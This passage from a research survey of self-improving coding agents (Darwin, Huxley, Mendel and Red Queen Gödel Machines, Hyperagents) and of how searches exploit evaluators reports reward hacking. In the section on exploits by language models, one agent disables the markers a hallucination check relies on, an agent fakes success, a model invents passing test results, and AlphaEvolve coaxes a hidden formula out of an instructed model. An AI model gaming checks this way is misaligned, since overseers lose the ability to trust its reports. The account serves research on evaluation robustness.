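For agents built on language models, that second limit rules out almost every change an agent could make to itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems bound to help a coding agent but may confuse one working in a set-up the tool wasn't designed for. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will respond. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment, building the modified agent and measuring how well it does.

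An experiment establishes less than Schmidhuber's proof would, because the proof would cover everything the rewritten program goes on to do, including its later rewrites. A benchmark score measures only how well the new agent solves a sample of tasks now.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was deliberately simple. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then ran for 80 iterations.

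1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely.
2. It examines the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and writes a description of one feature to add.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and goes on to larger sets if it does well enough.
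5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included viewing files by line, replacing part of the text instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model select the best.

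Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
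| No archive, parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The third row comes close to testing whether the improver itself got better. On SWE-bench, the system gained 19 points with the old improver and 30 with changing improvers. Most of the progress therefore didn't require self-improvement, but the other 11 points may have come from it.

Part of the advantage seems to have come from the improved agents breaking their own code less often, which left more candidates to choose from. In the last column, 51.3% of 80 attempts is about 41 working agents, and 32.5% is 26. Producing more working agents counts as getting more from an equal number of attempts, but it doesn't show that the agents had better ideas about what to change. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points,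 but Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the reduced versions.

The archive mattered more, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A search that always edited the current best agent would have abandoned that lineage, much as a search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed the path to EQU in Avida.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of tasks, up from 19.0% in the original scaffold. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot helped other models much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three more tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality too, but such small differences could be due to chance.

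### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found it weak. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and another earlier system, the measure used to choose parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with their descendants' eventual performance.

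Their alternative scores an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The ideal measure would be the expected performance of the best agent the clade will contain when the search ends. The system estimates it by pooling all the test results so far:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

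For example, suppose agent A solves six tasks out of ten, and its two children solve two and one. Agent B solves only four, but its children solve six and seven. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has solved 9 of 30 tasks and B's has solved 17 of 30, so B is more likely to be the next parent. The system draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade and picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with fewer results, so clades with little evidence still get a chance.

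The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from reproduction. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, even if the agent fails the first nine tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses after each result whether to test an existing agent on one more task or create a new agent. It creates one when N<sup>α</sup> is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5 and ten agents, it would create the next agent after 100 results.

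The pooled estimate had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with long-term success on the two benchmarks. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 56.67%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 53.33% and used 2.38 times as much processor time for its search. The scores differ by only two tasks, so the difference in processor time is the more convincing result.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true value of every clade could accept and reject rewrites exactly as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. They assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources, and that every rewrite uses the same amount. The theorem does not establish how accurate the system's estimate of a clade's value is. The true value depends on the best future descendant, while the estimate averages over existing descendants, so it can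 undervalue a clade with one outstanding agent among many poor ones.

### Editing the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, hand-written step, designed for coding, to read the logs and decide what to improve. Getting better at coding may also make an agent better at editing itself, but there is no reason to expect this from getting better at judging research papers. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues put the whole improvement procedure inside the program that the system can edit. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

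They first ran it for 100 iterations on two tasks at once: predicting whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, they used reward functions for walking forward. For the final test, they used a different goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible, which requires jumping. These are the median test scores over five runs.

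| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents, which edit the improver, did about as well as the hand-adapted system, for which people wrote a new improver for each domain. The difference was not statistically significant.

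The meta agents added a log of scores across generations, a file of conclusions, and a check for one-sided answers. One conclusion was that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many. In one case, the check flagged a paper judge that was accepting 99% of submissions and was right 49% of the time. After the meta agent responded, the judge's accuracy rose to 63%.

The main test asked whether an improver developed on those two jobs was better at a third, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues measured this with imp@k, short for "improvement at k". A meta agent gets k attempts to produce better task agents from a starting agent A<sub>0</sub> and its descendants, and isn't allowed to change itself. If A* is the best of the resulting agents on a validation set and S is the score on separate test problems, then

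$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^{*}) - S(A_0).$$

With k = 50, the median results were as follows. All the starting task agents scored 0.0.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence that any of these systems produced a better improver. The comparison freezes both improvers, gives them the same number of attempts and tests them on a task that neither has worked on before. Nearly all the benefit comes from the meta agent, not from carrying over a task agent that was already partly suited to grading. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0 on the same test.

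The starting score of 0.0 exaggerates the gain. The first agent returned the base model's reply without putting it into the format the evaluator required, so it would have scored zero however well the model graded. Part of the improvement from 0.0 to about 0.6 therefore came from fixing the output format. The wide interval in the second row fits this explanation, since the original improver did well in some runs and made no progress in others. A fairer test would start from an agent that already answers in the right format.

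Longer runs also reduced the advantage. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred experience helped early in the search, but there is no good evidence that it improved the final result.

Zhang and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of attempts but did not match them by compute. An evolved meta agent may call the base model more often within each attempt, up to a time limit, so one that uses twice the compute per attempt could look like a better improver without being more efficient.

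Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, used a similar design for text-based games. One frozen model plays the games, rewrites the scaffold, and rewrites the procedure that rewrites the scaffold. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, and by 33.0 on the survival game Crafter. It did not improve on NetHack, a long and very difficult dungeon game. Zhou concludes that a new scaffold can't make up for abilities the model lacks, and that a search needs some successes to learn from.

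The model could reason at length while rewriting but not while playing. This isolates the effect of the scaffold, but a scaffold may add less to a model that can think before each move. Zhou also cites a 2026 evaluation in which automatic scaffold evolution sometimes did no better than using more computing on each task. Similarly, evolved programs sometimes did no better than random sampling. A self-improving agent should have to beat its starting version when that version is given an equal budget for repeated attempts.

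### Recombination between lineages

Each new agent in the Darwin and Huxley systems has one parent. If one branch of the family tree develops a better editing tool and another develops a better way to check answers, no agent gets both unless one branch reinvents what the other found. Holland expected crossover to help in this situation.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets branches share what they have learned. Each round selects two parents that score well and solve different tasks, then gives both parents their combined code changes, logs and attempts at unsolved tasks. The method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3%, respectively, for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that created the same number of new agents.

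Partway through, the experimenters replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both systems. The comparison between the systems is still fair, but the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% includes the effect of a better base model. Weng and colleagues suggest that progress sped up in the middle and later rounds because the archive had become more varied. But the experimenters also switched models in those rounds, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

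Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley system's way of choosing parents and changed what a parent sees when it edits itself. There are three kinds of edit:

- **Clonal mutation** shows the agent one of its own failed attempts, as in earlier systems.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** shows it two of its attempts at different tasks, so that it can look for a weakness they have in common.
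- **Cross-lineage hybridization** shows it how an agent from another branch handled a task that it failed.

The agent has to work out what the other agent did better from that agent's record, then write its own version, because no code passes between the branches. Like CodeEvolve's prompts, this approach avoids the main difficulty with subtree crossover.

Using the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the initial agent solved 50.8% of a 60-task Polyglot set. After 200 test attempts and 24 edits, the Mendel system's best agent solved 93.2% of that set and 93.3% of the full 225-task benchmark, so the improvement extended beyond the tasks used in the search. The Huxley system reached 77.9% on the smaller set with the same budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference was smaller, at 78.3% compared with 73.3%, or three tasks out of 60.

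The evolved scaffolds were also useful outside the settings in which they evolved. Without further changes, the Polyglot scaffold raised the same model's score from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The Huxley system's scaffold lowered that score from 16.7% to 13.3%. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench Verified raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on that benchmark from 45.0% to 75.0%.

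Removing reaction-norm mutation lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing hybridization lowered it to 74.6%. This is good evidence that information from other branches helps, but the scores are noisy. The version without hybridization did worse than the Huxley system, which has neither of the new edits. Either reaction-norm mutation is harmful by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the drop when it was removed, or scores vary by several points between runs by chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

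The experiments also don't show that the other agent has to come from the evolving population. A version of Jones's headless chicken test could replace that agent's record with one from an unrelated coding agent that solved the same task. If the replacement worked equally well, the benefit would come from seeing a solution rather than from combining what two lineages had found.

Liu and colleagues back up the experiments with a proof about a simplified model. An agent is a string of bits, each one a feature of the scaffold that is either right or wrong, and a task needs a certain set of features to be right. The agent sees that it failed a task but not which feature caused the failure. If it picks a suspect at random and repairs a faulty feature with probability s, then

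$$P(\text{fix}) = s \times \frac{\text{suspects that are faulty}}{\text{all suspects}}.$$

Suppose one failed task needs features 1 to 5 and another needs features 4 to 8. If feature 5 caused both failures, the agent can compare the tasks and narrow the possible causes from five features to two, 4 and 5, which raises its chance of picking the faulty one from 1/5 to 1/2. The proof shows that comparisons always help in this way if the evidence is "sound". But if feature 1 caused the first failure and feature 8 the second, the comparison leads the agent to features 4 and 5, which both work, and the chance of a fix falls to zero.

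The model also assumes that fitness is additive, so each repair brings the agent one step closer to the ideal regardless of its other features. Hill climbing already does well on additive problems, such as maximizing the number of ones in a bit string. In real scaffolds, features can depend on each other. For example, a new testing tool may help only if the agent also has time to use it. In simulations where comparisons did not improve diagnosis, the Mendel system did no better than the Huxley system. The proof therefore shows how comparisons could help, but the evidence that they do help with real code comes from the ablations.

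### What stayed fixed

All these systems change some of their own code, but people still fixed much of what determined the results.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Base model, tasks, evaluator, choice of parents, instructions for what to improve |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Base model, tasks, evaluator, choice of parents |
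| Hyperagents | Scaffold, including the improver | Base model, tasks, evaluator, number of iterations, usually the choice of parents |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Scaffold | Tasks, evaluator, choice of parents; people changed the base model |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Base model, tasks, evaluator, choice of parents, the three kinds of edit |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Scaffold and the procedure that edits it | Base model, tasks, evaluator, the program that edits that procedure |

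In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite one of these parts, the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. As with the discovered neural architectures, the agents mostly rebuilt something that people had already invented. In every run, they produced versions of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that favours options that have scored well or that the search has seldom tried. The average score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the hand-written rule, but none of these differences was significant.

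Preventing agents from accessing the evaluator also protects the experiment. In a separate test, one Darwin Gödel Machine agent raised its score by faking success.

Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be responsible. The fixed base model is another plausible limit. A better scaffold can make use of more of a model's existing abilities, and the large early gains suggest that the simple starting scaffolds left much of that ability unused, but the amount of unused ability is limited.

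### When the model itself changes

To get past that limit, the search would have to improve the base model. A small loop of this kind already exists. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the training of Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve runs on. The affected routine ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The company also said that work on such routines now took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineers' time.

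A 1% saving is real but very weak feedback. Suppose Google used the saved time to train a slightly better Gemini, AlphaEvolve used that model to find another saving, and the cycle continued with each saving half as large as the last. The total saving would never exceed 2%. For the gains to keep growing, each round would have to make the next at least as productive, and the time that can be saved in any one routine is limited. The time saved for engineers may matter more, because they can spend it on other parts of the model.

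AI systems could contribute much more if they could choose good research directions. To test whether they can, researchers could have a model design experiments and draw the conclusions while a fixed coding agent carries out the experiments. The results would then depend on the model's judgement instead of its programming skill.

Such a test measures what a model can do, so even a high score would not show how much the model had contributed to its successor. To measure that contribution, a laboratory would have to compare its progress with and without help from its own models, keeping everything else the same.

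### A simple model of feedback

A one-line equation shows what would have to be measured. Let C be a system's ability to do AI research, and suppose it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,C^{p}.$$

Here k stands for everything else that drives progress, such as computing power and staff, and p measures how strongly present ability affects further growth. A better system improves faster than a worse one if p is positive, but no faster if p is 0. The next improvement may also get harder to find as ability grows, which lowers p.

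The important question is whether p is below, equal to or above 1, because each doubling of C takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the one before. If C starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per month, the doublings take the following times.

| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 months | 11.7 | 16.6 | C keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 6.9 months | 6.9 | 6.9 | Exponential growth |
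| 2 | 5.0 months | 2.5 | 1.25 | C becomes infinite after 10 months |

Because no real system becomes infinite, a value of p above 1 means in practice that growth speeds up until something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, limits it.

The table also shows that acceleration depends on what counts as an equal gain. Gains that add the same amount to C come faster over time whenever p is above 0, but gains that multiply C by the same factor do so only when p is above 1. Sunehag measures each step against the system that produced it, which is closer to the second kind of gain.

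Current data don't determine p, partly because C has no agreed unit. If C doubles every year, p is 1, but if the same progress is measured by the logarithm of C, which rises by the same amount every year, p is 0. Benchmark percentages are an even worse measure, because they can't go above 100 and must level off even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

A second obstacle is that k has not stayed constant. If ability has no effect on further growth, so that p is 0, but spending on research doubles every three months, C will soon double every three months too. A steady doubling could therefore come from strong feedback with steady inputs or from rapidly growing inputs with no feedback.

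The self-rewriting agents avoid some of these problems, since their base model stays the same and researchers can repeat the runs. But the runs last only tens or hundreds of iterations, the number of model calls per iteration can change, and differences such as 0.640 against 0.610 are within the noise. Their levelling off is evidence about scaffolds around a frozen model, and p could be quite different when the model changes too. Estimating p in that case would take several generations in which each model helps to train the next, with computing power and staff either held constant or accounted for.

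## How search exploits its evaluator, and evaluators that adapt

Selection acts only on the score, so it can't distinguish a good candidate from one the evaluator overrates. As a search tries more candidates, it becomes more likely to find the evaluator's mistakes as well as better solutions.

### Why longer searches find larger errors

Suppose a candidate's score S is its true quality Q plus an error ε. Both vary independently between candidates, each with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a search scores N candidates and keeps the highest, half of the winner's score is error on average:

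$$S = Q + \varepsilon, \qquad E[\varepsilon_{\text{winner}}] = E[Q_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where m<sub>N</sub> is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. More search is still worthwhile here, because the winner's quality grows as fast as its error. But the winner is worse than it looks. With 1,000 candidates it scores 4.6 on average, and a second, independent test would give it only 2.3.

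A loophole does more damage than random noise. Suppose one candidate in 1,000, of average quality, triggers a bug that gives it the highest possible score.

| Candidates tried | Winner's average error without the loophole | Chance that some candidate uses the loophole | Winner's average true quality with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
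| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The winner's score keeps rising as the search gets longer, but its true quality rises at first and then collapses. Evolution makes this worse because offspring inherit code that exploits a loophole, but not a parent's lucky score. Testing a candidate several times reduces the noise in its score but leaves the loophole in place.

### Loopholes that searches have found

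An early case is the EURISKO heuristic that got a top rating by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Heuristics could change the records that determined their ratings, and doing so was easier than making a discovery.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 unexpected results from the work of more than 50 researchers. In several cases, the score measured the wrong thing. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump and scored the height of their centre of gravity, which sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its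 foot up and fell head first. Its score was almost ten times higher than a real jumper's.

Other exploits relied on faults in the evaluator's software. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs, compared each candidate's output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and wrapped round to zero. The simulator then reported no stress on the aircraft, so the controllers got perfect scores.

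In the most troubling case, organisms behaved differently when they were being tested. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how organisms evolve without reproducing any faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

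Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage in the main environment. None of this required an organism to represent the test or want to pass it, because the test removed only those fast mutants that reproduced faster during it.

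Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions, so their collection is weak evidence of how common such exploits are.

### Exploits by language models

Systems that use language models to write code find the same kinds of loophole. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

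To detect invented tool calls, the researchers' code put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. Another scored 2 after only two changes to its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers to the log, although its instructions said not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing wrong even though the model kept inventing tool calls.

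A comment in the changed code describes the change as replacing text markers with a structured format. The change could have been deliberate evasion or careless tidying, and selection would have favoured it either way. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents. They report that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see those functions, but give no rates.

AlphaEvolve also exploited its evaluators on math problems. In a blog post about that work, *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao wrote that the system was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the code that checked its answers. Some proposed solutions were degenerate, and others took advantage of checks that accepted approximate answers too easily. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, the function can drop below zero between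 them and still pass.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a guessing game whose evaluator contained a language model. AlphaEvolve's programs earned 1,000 units for each hidden function they identified. They could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 to ask a simple question of a cheap model that had access to the function. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but with the right wording, it would repeat the whole formula while explaining whether the function was periodic. The best programs differed mainly in how quickly they could get it to do this.

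The researchers then allowed only yes-or-no answers. This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered hard questions wrongly, so good programs could lose points. The same problem arose in a logic puzzle where cheap models played three guards. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions. The search then used many iterations to reword the questions.

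### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to rewrite the score so that the exploit no longer improves it. In one of AlphaEvolve's problems, the goal is to find a convex polygon in which every vertex is the same distance from four others. A program can nearly satisfy this by crowding several vertices together, since points close together are at nearly equal distances from any other point. The researchers therefore set the polygon's diameter to 1 and divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. If the shortest side is 0.01, this multiplies the error by 10,000. Designing such a rule requires knowing the problem well, and the rule does not prevent other exploits.

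A stricter evaluator may also exclude good answers. In a problem about points and lines, ordinary computer arithmetic can't reliably determine whether a line passes exactly through a point. Restricting the search to points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts made exact checks possible but ruled out some valid arrangements. Formal proof is an even stricter test. For one family of constructions in three dimensions, the AI system AlphaProof produced a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions the argument was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

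ASI-Arch, which searches for attention layers, guards against results that look too good. It caps how much an unusually good result can add to a design's score, and it rejects designs with an implausibly low training loss, which can mean that a bug gives the layer access to the words it is supposed to predict. But the same rules would undervalue or reject a real breakthrough.

Held-out tests, which the search never uses, can reveal an exploit even if nobody anticipated it. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that covers an n × n grid with as few rectangles as possible, leaving one cell uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for any n, but the evaluator used only perfect squares, such as 36. Tests on other sizes revealed that one evolved program was optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent otherwise. However, the search can't learn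 from held-out examples, and if people keep using held-out scores to choose between candidates, those scores become part of the selection too.

Evaluating candidates repeatedly reduces the noise in their scores. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, a mathematics exam. The searches selected scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 exam, with three evaluations per question. The selected scaffolds were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the 2025 exam, while a simple majority vote over several answers lost only about five points. The 2025 exam may have been harder, but that would affect both methods. When the researchers scored the scaffolds ten times on the 2024 exam, they also found lower accuracy than the searches had measured.

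The simple model of noise explains most of this. According to Gideoni and colleagues, reducing the standard deviation of a typical scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points takes about 60 evaluations per question. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, three per question leave it at about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about five points above its true accuracy.

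Scoring a scaffold once on a typical validation set costs one to ten dollars, and running sixty evaluations per question costs 20 times as much as running three. Gideoni and colleagues suggest testing every scaffold cheaply and repeating the test only for the top 20%, which costs about half as much as testing them all thoroughly. With this method and a more robust way of comparing scores, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

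### An evaluator that changes during the search

Some tasks, such as writing a paper, have no reliable test. A benchmark can check whether a reviewer agrees with human decisions about papers, but it can't score a newly written one. A language model can act as the reviewer, but a writer that evolves against a fixed reviewer may just learn what that reviewer accepts. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Only half the papers in the human-written set used to test reviewers had been good enough for acceptance.

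Their system changes the evaluator during the search. Its name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system chooses parents by the success of their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. Each candidate contains agents that do the work, evaluators that judge it, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them.

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores the agents' work until another replaces it. The period with a single evaluator is called an epoch.
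2. The search edits and tests agents. The same edits can produce new evaluators, which the system tests on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected.
3. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with its challengers on the anchor and installs the best. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents and any scores from other sources, such as software tests.
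5. A new epoch begins, and the system rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

To allow for noise, step 3 compares evaluators on a cautious estimate of their accuracy, which the true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability, rather than on their raw accuracy. An evaluator that gets 45 out of 50 right has an estimate of about 0.8, so it would beat one that gets five out of five right, which has an estimate of 0.61.

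Step 4 is necessary because scores from a lenient evaluator and a strict one aren't comparable. Without it, an agent that passed 18 of 20 tests under the lenient evaluator would still outrank a better agent that passed 12 of 20 under the strict one. When Iacob and colleagues turned off erasure, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement. The number of evaluations doubles from each checkpoint to the next (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so rescoring can add at most two evaluations for each original one.

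### Did the changing evaluator help?

The main coding test used DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. In one run of each system, the best agent from the Red Queen system solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of about three tasks out of 166. These differences are too small to rule out chance.

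Both searches could run software tests on the agents' code. The Red Queen system added a code reviewer, which judged each change without seeing the tests. Iacob and colleagues later compared the reviewers' verdicts with the test results. The final reviewer accepted 21% of the changes that failed the tests, while all the earlier ones had accepted more than 80%. The winning coding agent appeared after only three of the 11 reviewer replacements, when the reviewers were still accepting almost everything, so they could hardly have guided the search by separating good code from bad. The search for better reviewers may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes altered code shared by the coding and reviewing roles, or changed both roles.

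The final reviewer also rejected a lot of good work. On 337 changes that both it and an earlier reviewer judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, but only 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. Averaged equally over passing and failing changes, accuracy rose from 52% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

The results on papers show the effect of changing the evaluator more clearly. A reviewer evolved in a fixed search, without replacement, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of those by the system's two best AI writers. However, it agreed with human decisions only 80% of the time, compared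 with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed search.

Writers from the Red Queen system also did better with a panel of four automated reviewers, which accepted 40.5% of the best writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed search. The gain appeared with all four reviewers, including three from outside the system. The papers may be better, or the writer may have found ways to persuade language models in general.

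In mathematics, the result depended on the choice of graders. The system's best proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people. However, one of the three graders had evolved alongside that writer. Without that grader, the writer averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08.

### Whether the anchor is still the limit

Replacing the evaluator moves the problem to the anchor, which stays fixed. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one confines them to the judgements it contains. They also prove that improvement on the anchor must end. If the comparison at each checkpoint uses every example, a new evaluator must get at least one more right to replace the old one. An anchor of 100 examples therefore allows at most 100 replacements, after which the evaluator is fixed again. The real system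 uses estimates, so it can install a slightly worse evaluator by mistake.

The anchor may also fail to cover what the search produces. For the DeepSWE reviewers, the anchor consisted of code by other models, and its failing examples passed 91% of their tests on average. Several reviewers were selected for their performance on that anchor but still accepted nearly all the failing code from the search itself.

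Adding the AI-written papers that earlier reviewers accepted is an attempt to close this gap. A new reviewer's score was then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_{+} + \tfrac{1}{4}p_{-} + \tfrac{1}{4}r,$$

where p<sub>+</sub> and p<sub>−</sub> are its accuracy on human-written papers that people accepted and rejected, and r is the share of the added papers that it rejects. Rejecting everything scores 0.5, the same as accepting everything, so a reviewer can't win by being harsh about all papers. But the added papers have no human labels, and a reviewer earns the full last quarter by rejecting all of them, including any good ones. It could do this by recognising the style of a language model. Similar acceptance rates for human and AI papers don't settle the matter, because nobody knows how many of the AI papers deserved acceptance. Iacob and colleagues showed none of them to human reviewers.

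## What selection makes agents pursue

The organisms in Charles Ofria's Avida experiment evolved to stop reproducing during his test, without needing a goal to do so. People arguing about what evolved agents will pursue often fail to distinguish the score that a search maximises, the traits that persist under selection, and the goals, if any, that an agent itself acts on. Researchers can measure scores and traits directly, but most claims about inner goals still rest on argument.

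### Traits that spread without a score

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes, whereas Tierra and Avida each started with a hand-written program that could copy itself. Its "soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. The system repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the combined program and splits it back into two. The language extends Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, and lets a program overwrite itself and its partner. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.

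Although nobody scores the programs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds of pairing in 40% of 1,000 runs. They did so about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. The outcome depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, where the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long.

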